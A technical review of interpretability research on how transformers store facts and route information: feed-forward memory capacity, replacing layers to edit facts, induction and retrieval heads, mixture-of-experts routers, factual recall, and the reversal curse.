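Attention reads the residual stream as usual, but every feed-forward layer gets only the embedding of the current token. At "France", a given layer adds the same vector whether the sentence is about capitals or wine. A lookup table of precomputed outputs, one for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, can therefore replace the layer. Because of this design, these layers do no routing, and nothing they store depends on context.

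Jaiswal and colleagues then scaled down the feed-forward output in a model with about a billion parameters. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70% on predicting the last word of a passage, by 39% on easy science questions and by 31% on a third task that they classed as recall. It fell by between 1% and 11% on the four tasks they classed as reasoning. They take this as evidence that feed-forward layers matter most for stored knowledge. We put less weight on this evidence because the model began at 52% on Winogrande, a reasoning task with two options, where guessing would give about 50%. Predicting the last word of a passage also depends heavily on information in the passage.

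The separation made the model worse at predicting text. With 737 million parameters in total, the ordinary transformer reached a perplexity of 19.7 on web text (lower is better) and the modified one 22.1. Even with 1.2 billion parameters, the modified model reached only 20.9. Letting about three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters read the residual stream again, in a billion-parameter model, closed most of the gap. Feed-forward layers in ordinary transformers therefore seem to do useful work that a table of facts about single tokens can't do.

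### How many facts fit

Another way to study storage is to count. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove a lower bound on the number of parameters a memory needs. Suppose each of P parameters takes b bits, so that the network has at most 2^(bP) different settings. There are |V|^|K| ways to give each of |K| keys one of |V| values. A network that can store any of these lists needs a different setting for each one, so

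bP ≥ |K| log₂|V|

For 1,000 facts with 1,000 possible values each, the right-hand side is 1,000 × 9.97, or about 10,000 bits. A memory with 16-bit parameters therefore needs at least 623 parameters.

The bound can rule out a candidate for storage. A component with 500 sixteen-bit parameters can hold at most 8,000 bits, so it can't be the only store of that list, regardless of what happens when it is ablated. The bound applies only to arbitrary lists. If the facts follow a pattern, a network can store them in fewer bits.

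Trained models use far fewer than 16 bits of each parameter. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a well-trained transformer stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies with random attributes, so they could calculate how much there was to learn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, estimates that one person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the attributes of a million people would take about 24 million parameters, and storing the list of 1,000 facts would take 5,000.

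The estimate depends on how often a model sees each fact during training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100.

Later estimates vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random token sequences, measured how much the trained models helped to compress them, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, got between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter on random sequences of zeros and ones, counting a sequence as memorized once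 the model predicted 90% of it correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from how many facts they store, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. These studies used different data, training and definitions of success, so we wouldn't conclude much from the differences.

All of these estimates treat capacity as roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which Basareh and colleagues dispute. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a list of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact and much more tuning than in earlier studies. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table were enough.

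However, each entity in their lists had its own token, so the embedding table grew with the list. At the largest list size, the table contained 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter in the network gives 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest lists, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

We can also use the counting argument to locate the facts. The largest list has 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers each, so storing it takes about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table could hold only about 148,000 bits. Most of the list must therefore be in the embedding table, and the feed-forward layer can't be the main store. This result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have a fixed vocabulary and spread most names over several tokens. But it shows that a transformer doesn't have to store its facts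 in the feed-forward layers.

### Margin and noisy queries

The main result of Garcia and colleagues is about the feed-forward layer itself. Under their strict definition, a layer stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value. The margin of a fact against one wrong value is the difference between the two dot products, as in the example with 1 and 0.6. The layer stores the set when the smallest margin over all facts and wrong values is above zero.

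They split the margin into a signal, which comes from the fact we ask about, and cross-talk, which comes from all the others. In the two-item example, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.6. A feed-forward layer can achieve a larger margin than a plain matrix because its neurons can change the overlap between keys. Garcia and colleagues construct a layer of the form B(Ax ⊙ Gx), where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. They build B by summing, over all facts, the outer product of the fact's value and the neuron outputs for its key. In this layer, the overlap between two keys is approximately the square of their dot product. For k₁ and k₂, the overlap drops from 0.6 to 0.36, which raises the margin from 0.4 to 0.64.

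This design spreads every fact over all the neurons, so it also differs from the picture in which each neuron stores one memory. Garcia and colleagues point out that storing facts in individual neurons would use parameters less efficiently.

For F facts whose keys and values point in random directions, they prove that

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the input vector and C is a constant. The logarithm appears because the right answer has to beat the largest of many random disturbances, and the largest one grows slowly as their number increases. To keep the margin above zero, md must grow in proportion to F log F, and md is proportional to the number of parameters. The lower bound for F keys and F values is also F log F, so no other design can scale better by more than a constant factor. (If we count bits and not parameters, their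 construction costs an extra logarithmic factor.) In practice, gradient descent still finds more compact memories. Their best construction without gradient descent needed six to ten times as many parameters as trained layers for the same facts.

Keys and values in real models do not point in random directions, and when they cluster, cross-talk grows and the bound gains penalty factors. Garcia and colleagues tested their construction on inputs and outputs from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and found that it still followed the predicted scaling. But the "facts" in that test were pairs of vectors, and the test doesn't show how Qwen's own weights store facts.

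A positive margin is enough to retrieve the right value only if the query exactly matches the key. In a transformer, attention delivers the query and usually mixes in something from other tokens. If it delivers 0.7k₁ + 0.3k₂ to the plain matrix W, the output is (0.88, 0.72) and the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.16. With an equal mixture, the margin would be zero. A model can therefore fail to retrieve a fact with a small margin even when the fact is stored in its weights.

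To test this, Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer to pick out one key from a string of junk tokens, froze it, and attached feed-forward layers of different widths that stored 2,048 facts. Some of the feed-forward layers answered every query correctly on their own but failed in the combined model. Accuracy recovered only when the margin was well above zero. The error in the query also grew with the number of junk tokens, so longer inputs need a larger margin.

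### Replacing a whole feed-forward layer

The same group then repeated the toy network's table transplant in a small transformer. They wrote 16,384 book-author pairs as sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell", with 16 phrasings for each pair. They trained a feed-forward layer on its own to return the author for each book. Then they froze it, inserted it into a one-layer transformer, and trained the rest of the model. A small extra module handled the wording of the sentences.

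After training, they assigned new authors to 1,638 books, or 10% of the facts. They then replaced the old feed-forward layer with a new one trained on the complete revised list, and left the rest of the transformer unchanged.

They scored the result with the harmonic mean of three accuracies: on the changed facts, on new phrasings of those facts, and on the facts that should have stayed the same. The harmonic mean is low if any of the three is low. They compared the swap with three established methods that edit existing weights.

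| Method | Changed facts | New phrasings | Unchanged facts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer replacement | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The swap barely affected how well the model predicted the other words in the sentences, raising perplexity on them by 2%.

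This isn't quite a fair comparison of editing methods. The replacement layer learned all 16,384 facts from a complete list. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, which is why editing methods exist. How well they work on trained language models is a separate question.

Swapping the layer gives much stronger evidence of storage than an ablation does, because the experimenters chose the new answers in advance and got them by changing only that layer, while the other facts stayed intact. The rest of the transformer kept using the same vector for each book, so the addressing convention didn't change either. The swap doesn't separate the roles of the matrices inside the layer, because it replaced both the keys and the values.

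In another test, the group trained a transformer around a layer that stored one set of facts, then replaced all of those facts at once by swapping in a layer that stored a different set. They counted the design as successful only if the transformer correctly answered every question about the new facts.

The evidence is also very narrow. The model had one layer and learned one relation from template sentences, in which each title and each author was a single token. The memory was already full and frozen when training began, so the rest of the model had to learn to use it. The facts could hardly have been stored anywhere else, because the researchers fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices and removed the residual connections that would have let information bypass the memory.

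When Garcia and colleagues relaxed the test to require only correct answers about the facts used in training, the transformers handled two to eight times as many facts with the same number of feed-forward parameters. They think the attention layer helped store the facts, and other work has found attention heads that hold facts. The layer replacement shows that a transformer can use a feed-forward layer as an exchangeable memory, but not whether ordinary training produces such a memory.

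### Restoring old weights after new training

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by updating all the weights together. They trained a transformer with one attention layer on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. Halfway through, they replaced every sequence with a new one. By the end, the model had learned the second set and forgotten the first.

A hybrid model then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. With no further training, it predicted the first set of sequences better than chance. The final attention weights came from a model that had lost those sequences, so the feed-forward weights must have brought back at least part of the memory.

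Full recovery was probably impossible. Attention supplies the address, and 40,000 further training steps may have changed how it encodes that address. Old feed-forward weights that receive slightly different addresses should produce this kind of partial recall. A hybrid with the old attention weights and the new feed-forward weights would help show how much of the first set was stored in attention.

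Other measurements suggest that attention had learned a code that works for any sequence. The researchers showed the model 1,000 sequences that were not in its training data and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time from the attention output but stayed well below 50% from the feed-forward output. Models also learned the second set of sequences much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorized some of them after a single presentation. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that attention learns a reusable way to identify a sequence and the feed-forward layer stores what comes next.

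Random bits have no subjects or relations, so the experiment can't show how a model stores facts about France. It does avoid one of the main limitations of the layer replacement, because nobody filled the memory in advance or prevented attention from storing anything.

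## Routing: how attention heads select and carry information

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of an attention head in a form that separates where the head reads from what it writes. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

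where W_V is the value matrix, W_O is the output matrix, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. The attention weights come from

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)/√d

The value and output matrices appear only in the first formula, and the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, appear only in the second, so researchers can study the two operations separately. If two later positions give "France" the same attention weight, they receive the same vector from it, even if the two positions contain different information.

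The division between a head's query-key and value-output parts causes a specific kind of error. Elhage and colleagues often found it in the trained weights of one-layer models with attention but no feed-forward layers. If a head in such a model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the query-key part determines only how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", while the value-output part writes the same information about "keep" in both cases.

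The value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. For any invertible matrix M of the right size, replacing W_O with W_O M and W_V with M⁻¹W_V gives the same head, just as many pairs of selector and table gave the same toy network. Content therefore can't be assigned to the value matrix rather than the output matrix, or the reverse. The product also limits how much a head can carry. With 128 dimensions per head and a residual stream of 4,096, the head can move at most 128 independent numbers from one position to another.

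Researchers can check whether a head copies tokens by multiplying its value-output matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. The resulting table shows how much attending to each token raises the score of every possible next token. In a copying head, tokens mostly raise their own scores. Elhage and colleagues summarised these tables by their eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own probability. By this measure, they found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, but they warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. A value-output matrix can also encode facts of its own.

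### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because components exchange information through it and it does no computation itself. It also has no weights, so it can't store facts.

The residual stream differs from a bus in other ways. A bus normally carries one item at a time from one sender until the next item replaces it, whereas each contribution to the residual stream stays in the sum until a later component cancels it. Components can avoid interfering with each other by writing in different directions, a bit like using different wires. These directions aren't labelled, and the model would behave exactly as before if someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix connected to it to match.

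Researchers can trace connections between components from their weights. They multiply the output matrix of one component by the input matrix of a later one. If the product is close to zero, the later component doesn't read the earlier one's output.

The stream is crowded because many neurons share each of its dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four neurons per dimension, so 25 layers have 100. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading information from the stream and writing its negative back. If so, ablating one of them could spoil an answer by leaving in the stream information that it would have removed, even though it neither stored nor carried anything the answer needs.

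### Induction heads

The clearest case of routing is a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers. The circuit uses one head in each layer to continue a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. For example, after "Mrs Calder lost her hat. Mrs", which we assume is seven tokens counting the full stop, it predicts "Calder".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Calder" attends one position back and copies "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Calder". That stream now represents both the token itself and the token before it, in different directions.
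2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" computes a query that represents "Mrs".
3. The induction head's key matrix reads the direction in which the previous-token head wrote. Its key at "Calder" therefore represents "Mrs", and this matches the query. If the match scores 5 and the other six positions score 0, "Calder" gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 6), or about 0.96.
4. The value-output part copies "Calder" to the final position, where it raises the score of "Calder" as the next token.

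If the text begins "Mrs Okafor" instead, the same weights return "Okafor". Elhage and colleagues also tried sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The model can't have learned the order of a random sequence during training, so the returned token must come from the prompt.

The link between "Mrs" and "Calder" exists only in the prompt, but an ablation could make it look as if the induction head stores it, because disabling that head removes its prediction of "Calder". Disabling the previous-token head has a similar effect, although that head carries "Mrs" rather than "Calder". The induction head needs "Mrs" to find the right position. Without a match, the induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

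The weights of the two heads encode a procedure for finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared and copying it, but not the content that the heads copy.

Several heads can share one step of the procedure. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) found that a single first-layer head did most of the previous-token step, while the second-layer heads shared the induction step. Ablating one of those second-layer heads might do little harm, even if the model can't perform induction without the group.

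### Freezing or randomising attention

Induction depends on a match between queries and keys, but training doesn't have to shape the query and key matrices. A two-layer transformer can still form an induction head when researchers freeze both matrices at their random starting values and train the rest of the model. Models trained this way also predict ordinary text about as well as fully trained transformers.

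The likely explanation is that a query depends on the residual stream as well as on the query matrix. Training can change what the embeddings and earlier layers write until the random matrices produce the right match, much as the rest of a memory chip is designed around its decoder. A working selection mechanism therefore doesn't have to be in the weights that compute the selection.

Fixing the attention weights themselves has a much larger effect. In this second design, each head mixes positions in random proportions that stay the same for every prompt, so a head at the final "Mrs" can't select "Calder" in one sentence and a word at a different position in another. The model forms no induction heads and is therefore at a disadvantage on tasks that require a specific detail from the prompt. It also predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer, although the gap is smaller than one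 might expect.

Models with random, fixed attention have still learned decimal addition perfectly, classified reviews as positive or negative, and done well at checking whether brackets balance. These tasks need information from several positions, but apparently they don't need a head to choose those positions based on their content.

Freezing the feed-forward layers at random values damages memorisation more than freezing the query and key matrices does, which fits the usual view that feed-forward layers store most of what a model memorises. But trained attention also contributes, since a model with frozen query and key matrices memorised only 2.25 bits per parameter, compared with 2.98 for the fully trained model. Attention might store some of the facts itself or help other components look up the facts they store, and these figures fit both explanations.

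### Heads that copy from long prompts

Large models also contain heads that find a passage in a long text and copy from it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls them retrieval heads. Despite their name, these heads do routing in the sense used here, because they take information from the prompt and not from the model's parameters.

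Wu and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they inserted a short statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. They counted a head as copying a token if the model was generating that token and the head's highest attention weight fell on the same token in the needle. A head's score was the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copied. They ran about 600 tests on each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths, and averaged each head's scores.

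In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The correlation between scores was above 0.8 for models derived from the same base model and below 0.1 for models from different families. The low correlation between families means little, because separately trained models number the heads within a layer arbitrarily.

High scores show only that a head attends to the right token, so Wu and colleagues also masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total. Every model's score on the needle test then fell below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the needle described a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's top attraction. The masked model still wrote fluent English, but it had lost access to the needle and recommended going to the beach.

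They then masked the same kind of heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct on other tasks. Scores on questions about recent news articles, which the model had to answer from the supplied text, fell by up to 23.1%. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, masking had little effect when the model answered straight away, but did considerable harm when it first wrote out its reasoning. A model that reasons in writing has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

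This contrast is more informative than a single ablation because it shows that the masked heads matter for using information in the text but not much for answers the model can give from memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that those answers come mainly from feed-forward layers, but their experiment doesn't test this because they masked only attention heads.

### Which heads do the copying

Later work confirmed that such heads exist but made it much less clear which heads they are. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the relevant passage, whether or not the model copies any words from it. They used 70 examples from a realistic question-answering task.

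In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, only 8 of the top 32 heads by Zhang and colleagues' measure were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure. Chance would give about one, so the two methods agree somewhat. Surprisingly, masking Zhang and colleagues' 32 heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking Wu and colleagues' 32 did much less damage, even though that test had been used to identify them. This may be because Wu and colleagues' measure favours heads that act at the last step, when the model produces the word, and misses heads that locate the passage earlier. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models use long texts, uses Zhang and colleagues' set because those heads work across a wider range of tasks.

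The active heads also change from one token to the next. Wu and colleagues had noticed that some heads copy only certain parts of a needle. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured which heads were copying at each step of generation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied per step, but 238 different heads copied at some point.

Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice. In the first run they recorded which heads were copying the token the model was about to produce, and in the second they masked those heads. Retrieval failed for almost every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list did far less harm. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they chose the first set knowing which heads pointed to the right token, but it does show that masking a fixed list can leave many other routes for the information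 intact.

They also masked more and more of the active heads. Other heads, including some from the fixed list, then began to copy from the needle, but not well enough to make up for the loss. With 20 heads masked, accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve a model. They masked these heads, collected the worse answers the model then gave, and trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 46.40 to 48.68 on a benchmark of long-text tasks with 128,000-token inputs. When they masked the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers, the score still rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. The largest relative gains were in citing sources and ranking passages, which both require the model to find information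 in its input.

Qwen3-8B improved less, and at 128,000 tokens masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki found that the method helps most in models where a few heads do most of the copying. A short list of heads therefore describes the routing better in some models than in others.

### Relaying information through other positions

Information can move between positions in several steps. If a head at position b copies from position a, and a later head at position c copies from b, then c receives information from a without attending to it. The attention weights multiply, so weights of 0.9 and 0.8 give an overall weight of 0.72. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. They found that these pairs mattered little in their two-layer model but expected them to matter more in larger models.

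*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-step process of this kind. A "gather" head first summarises a segment of the prompt, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, at a single token. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then reads these summaries and moves the relevant one to the position where the model uses it. Blocking attention from the last position to the words of an option might therefore have no effect, because the last position reads the summary instead. The paper argues that Wu and colleagues gave two different functions the same name.

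In these examples, the heads carry information that is in the prompt, but heads can also move information that the model has worked out. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models have a set of directions in the residual stream whose contents the models can put into words, and that some heads relay these contents between positions. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that Gurnee and colleagues ablated these heads at every position at once, so the results don't distinguish moving information to a new position from writing it at the same one.

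In Mazaheri's own experiment, each prompt contains a table that assigns arbitrary symbols to four languages, such as K to Japanese, followed by a passage in one of those languages. One version asks which symbol corresponds to the passage's language, and a control version asks whether the passage contains a question mark. The prompt doesn't label the passage's language, and the model needs to identify it only for the first question.

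In both versions, a simple classifier could identify the language from the residual stream at the end of the prompt far more often than chance. The residual stream there therefore contained some information about the language whether or not the question required it.

Mazaheri then patched activations at the end of the prompt with activations from a prompt about a passage in another language. He measured how highly the other language ranked among all words in the vocabulary a few layers later. To get this ranking, he used a linear map that estimates which words the residual stream is leading towards. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, the effect was strongest around layer 39. Patching the whole residual stream there improved the other language's rank by a factor of about 80, and patching only the attention output improved it by a factor of about 40. No feed-forward layer he tested in that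 range contributed positively. With the control question, patching the attention output improved the rank by a factor of only about 1.25.

Attention therefore brought much more information about the language to the end of the prompt when the question required it. This finding depends on measuring ranks on a logarithmic scale. The same data show no clear peak at any depth on a percentile scale, which barely distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth.

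A better rank also didn't necessarily change the model's answer. If the patch fully replaced the language, the model should give the symbol that the original table assigns to the new language. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 produced this answer in 29 of 80 cases where the model hadn't given it before, but patching the attention output at that layer did so in only one. Mazaheri concludes that the information attention gathers is necessary for the answer but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because his clearest ablation removed information from the whole residual stream, and ablating the single most important head had no statistically clear effect.

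He also could not find where in the passage the information came from, because patching parts of the passage had no effect. The experiment therefore shows where the information arrives but not the route it takes.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Attention heads learn to route, but in a mixture-of-experts model the designers also build in a component for that purpose: a router in each feed-forward layer that decides which experts process a given token. A typical router is a matrix with one row for each expert. It works in three steps:

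1. It takes the dot product of the residual-stream vector h with each row, which gives every expert a score.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores, for example two out of eight.
3. The layer runs only those experts on h and adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores after a softmax.

A router chooses which weights process a vector at its current position, whereas an attention head moves information between positions. The two mechanisms are largely independent. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that Wu and colleagues tested, has nearly the same retrieval heads as Mistral-7B, the ordinary model it was apparently derived from.

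A router's weights can also carry information about inputs. Training sets each row to respond to the vectors that its expert should receive, so the rows together encode a classification of inputs. If tokens about chemistry mostly go to the third expert, the third row must respond to something those tokens have in common. The router's choices also carry information about the current token. There are 28 ways to choose two experts out of eight, so each layer's choice can provide up to log₂ 28, or about 4.8, bits.

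Even so, a router is too small to store much of a model's knowledge. A router that takes vectors of 4,096 numbers and chooses among eight experts has 32,768 weights. If each expert consists of two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384, the eight experts have about 1.07 billion weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, the router could store about 65,000 bits and the experts more than 2 billion.

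A router may also do some of the addressing. If different experts store different facts, choosing an expert limits which facts the layer can return, as the selector did in the toy network, but more coarsely. A researcher could apply the substitution test for addressing by sending a token to an expert the router didn't choose. If the model then returned a specific wrong answer that belongs to another question, that would be good evidence that the router was selecting among stored items.

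## Retrieval: how a question brings a stored fact to the answer

In the toy network, retrieving "Paris" takes one pass through a selector and a table. A transformer spreads the same work over many layers and several token positions. Most research on how it does this starts from the account that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Each prompt gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the missing word is the attribute. Their account has three steps:

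1. Enrichment: early feed-forward layers add stored facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Relation transfer: attention carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt.
3. Extraction: in later layers, attention heads at the last position read from the enriched subject and bring over the attribute that fits the relation.

For "The capital of France is", the residual stream at "France" would gain Paris, the euro and other facts about the country, and a head at "is" would then select Paris. In this account, enrichment retrieves many facts at once, using the subject's name as the address. Relation transfer is routing, and extraction is also largely routing because it selects among facts already in the activations.

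### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when information reaches the last position, testing GPT-2 and GPT-J each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Blocking that position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation in earlier layers and the subject in later ones, whatever their order in the prompt.

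"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured enrichment, the build-up of information about a subject across layers, at the subject's last token. At each layer, it multiplied the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". It then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%, while the average of the subject's token embeddings gave about 4% in GPT-2.

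Zeroing the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Enrichment therefore depends on early feed-forward layers, although this ablation can't show whether they store the facts or only prepare the subject's name for a later lookup.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top token in at least one attention layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject.

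The heads apparently did more than copy the most prominent fact, since when attention ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's residual stream was about 1,000. Extraction also depended on enrichment. Giving the heads subject vectors from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

The account leaves almost a third of the prompts unexplained, and the unembedding matrix gives only a rough reading of vectors from early layers. The account may also fit some model families better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison, found that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type models but that attention matters more in Qwen models. Later weight-transplant experiments suggest that recall uses two pathways.

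### Enrichment over several layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined enrichment more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They first froze the vector at the subject after a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same vector there. The models still answered correctly when the freeze began, on average, after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

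They then searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's vector has to pass through. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vector through a few chosen layers and fed the skipped layers the vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel. The minimal paths had 5.9 steps on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

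In more than 80% of cases, the search also found a second path that ended in deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer retrieves a given fact. They don't know whether the models use the second path in an ordinary run.

A layer on one of these paths doesn't necessarily store anything. Hochman and colleagues point out that it may extract part of the attribute, prepare the vector for extraction, or convert what earlier layers extracted. The freezing experiment also lets computation continue at the other positions. If the model answers correctly with Merkel's vector frozen after layer 5, that vector may already contain "German", or it may only identify Merkel well enough for later layers to look up her language at the last position.

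### Memorized biographies and unanswered questions

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew every sentence the models had seen. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, in that order, with one sentence for each. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies until the models predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

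The models learned the answers about the first half almost perfectly. On the second half, a 124-million-parameter model averaged only 9.7% accuracy across the six attributes. It did best, at 33%, on birth dates, the only attribute that always came straight after the name. A 682-million-parameter model also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

Changing the training text made a large difference:

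| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about the second half |
| --- | --- |
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the final layer's activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on varied and shuffled biographies, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes as soon as the person's name had appeared.

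The first model had apparently learned to retrieve the employer from the preceding text, which included the birth date and university, rather than from the name. A question supplies only the name. In the toy network's terms, the table contained the right entry, but the selector responded to the wrong input. The model could still produce the employer when completing the original biography, but fine-tuning on questions didn't teach it to retrieve the employer from the name alone.

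When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest, so the model may learn a general way of attaching facts to names.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help if the order of the two names never changes. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each with 30 paraphrases that kept the order.

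After training with the description first, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. After training with the name first, it produced the description 50.0% of the time when given the name, and the name 0.0% of the time when given the description. In that reverse test, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

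The failure to reverse a statement arises when the model has to get the fact from its weights, since models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

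The outer-product memory has the same asymmetry. Suppose W = vkᵀ stores a link from the key k for Uriah Hawthorne to the value v for "Abyssal Melodies". If k has length 1, multiplying W by k returns v. Multiplying W by v returns v(k·v), which is close to zero when the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. To get k back, the network would have to multiply v by the transpose, kvᵀ. The network can therefore use the link in only one direction, even though W contains enough information for both. Nobody has shown that GPT-3's weights work this way.

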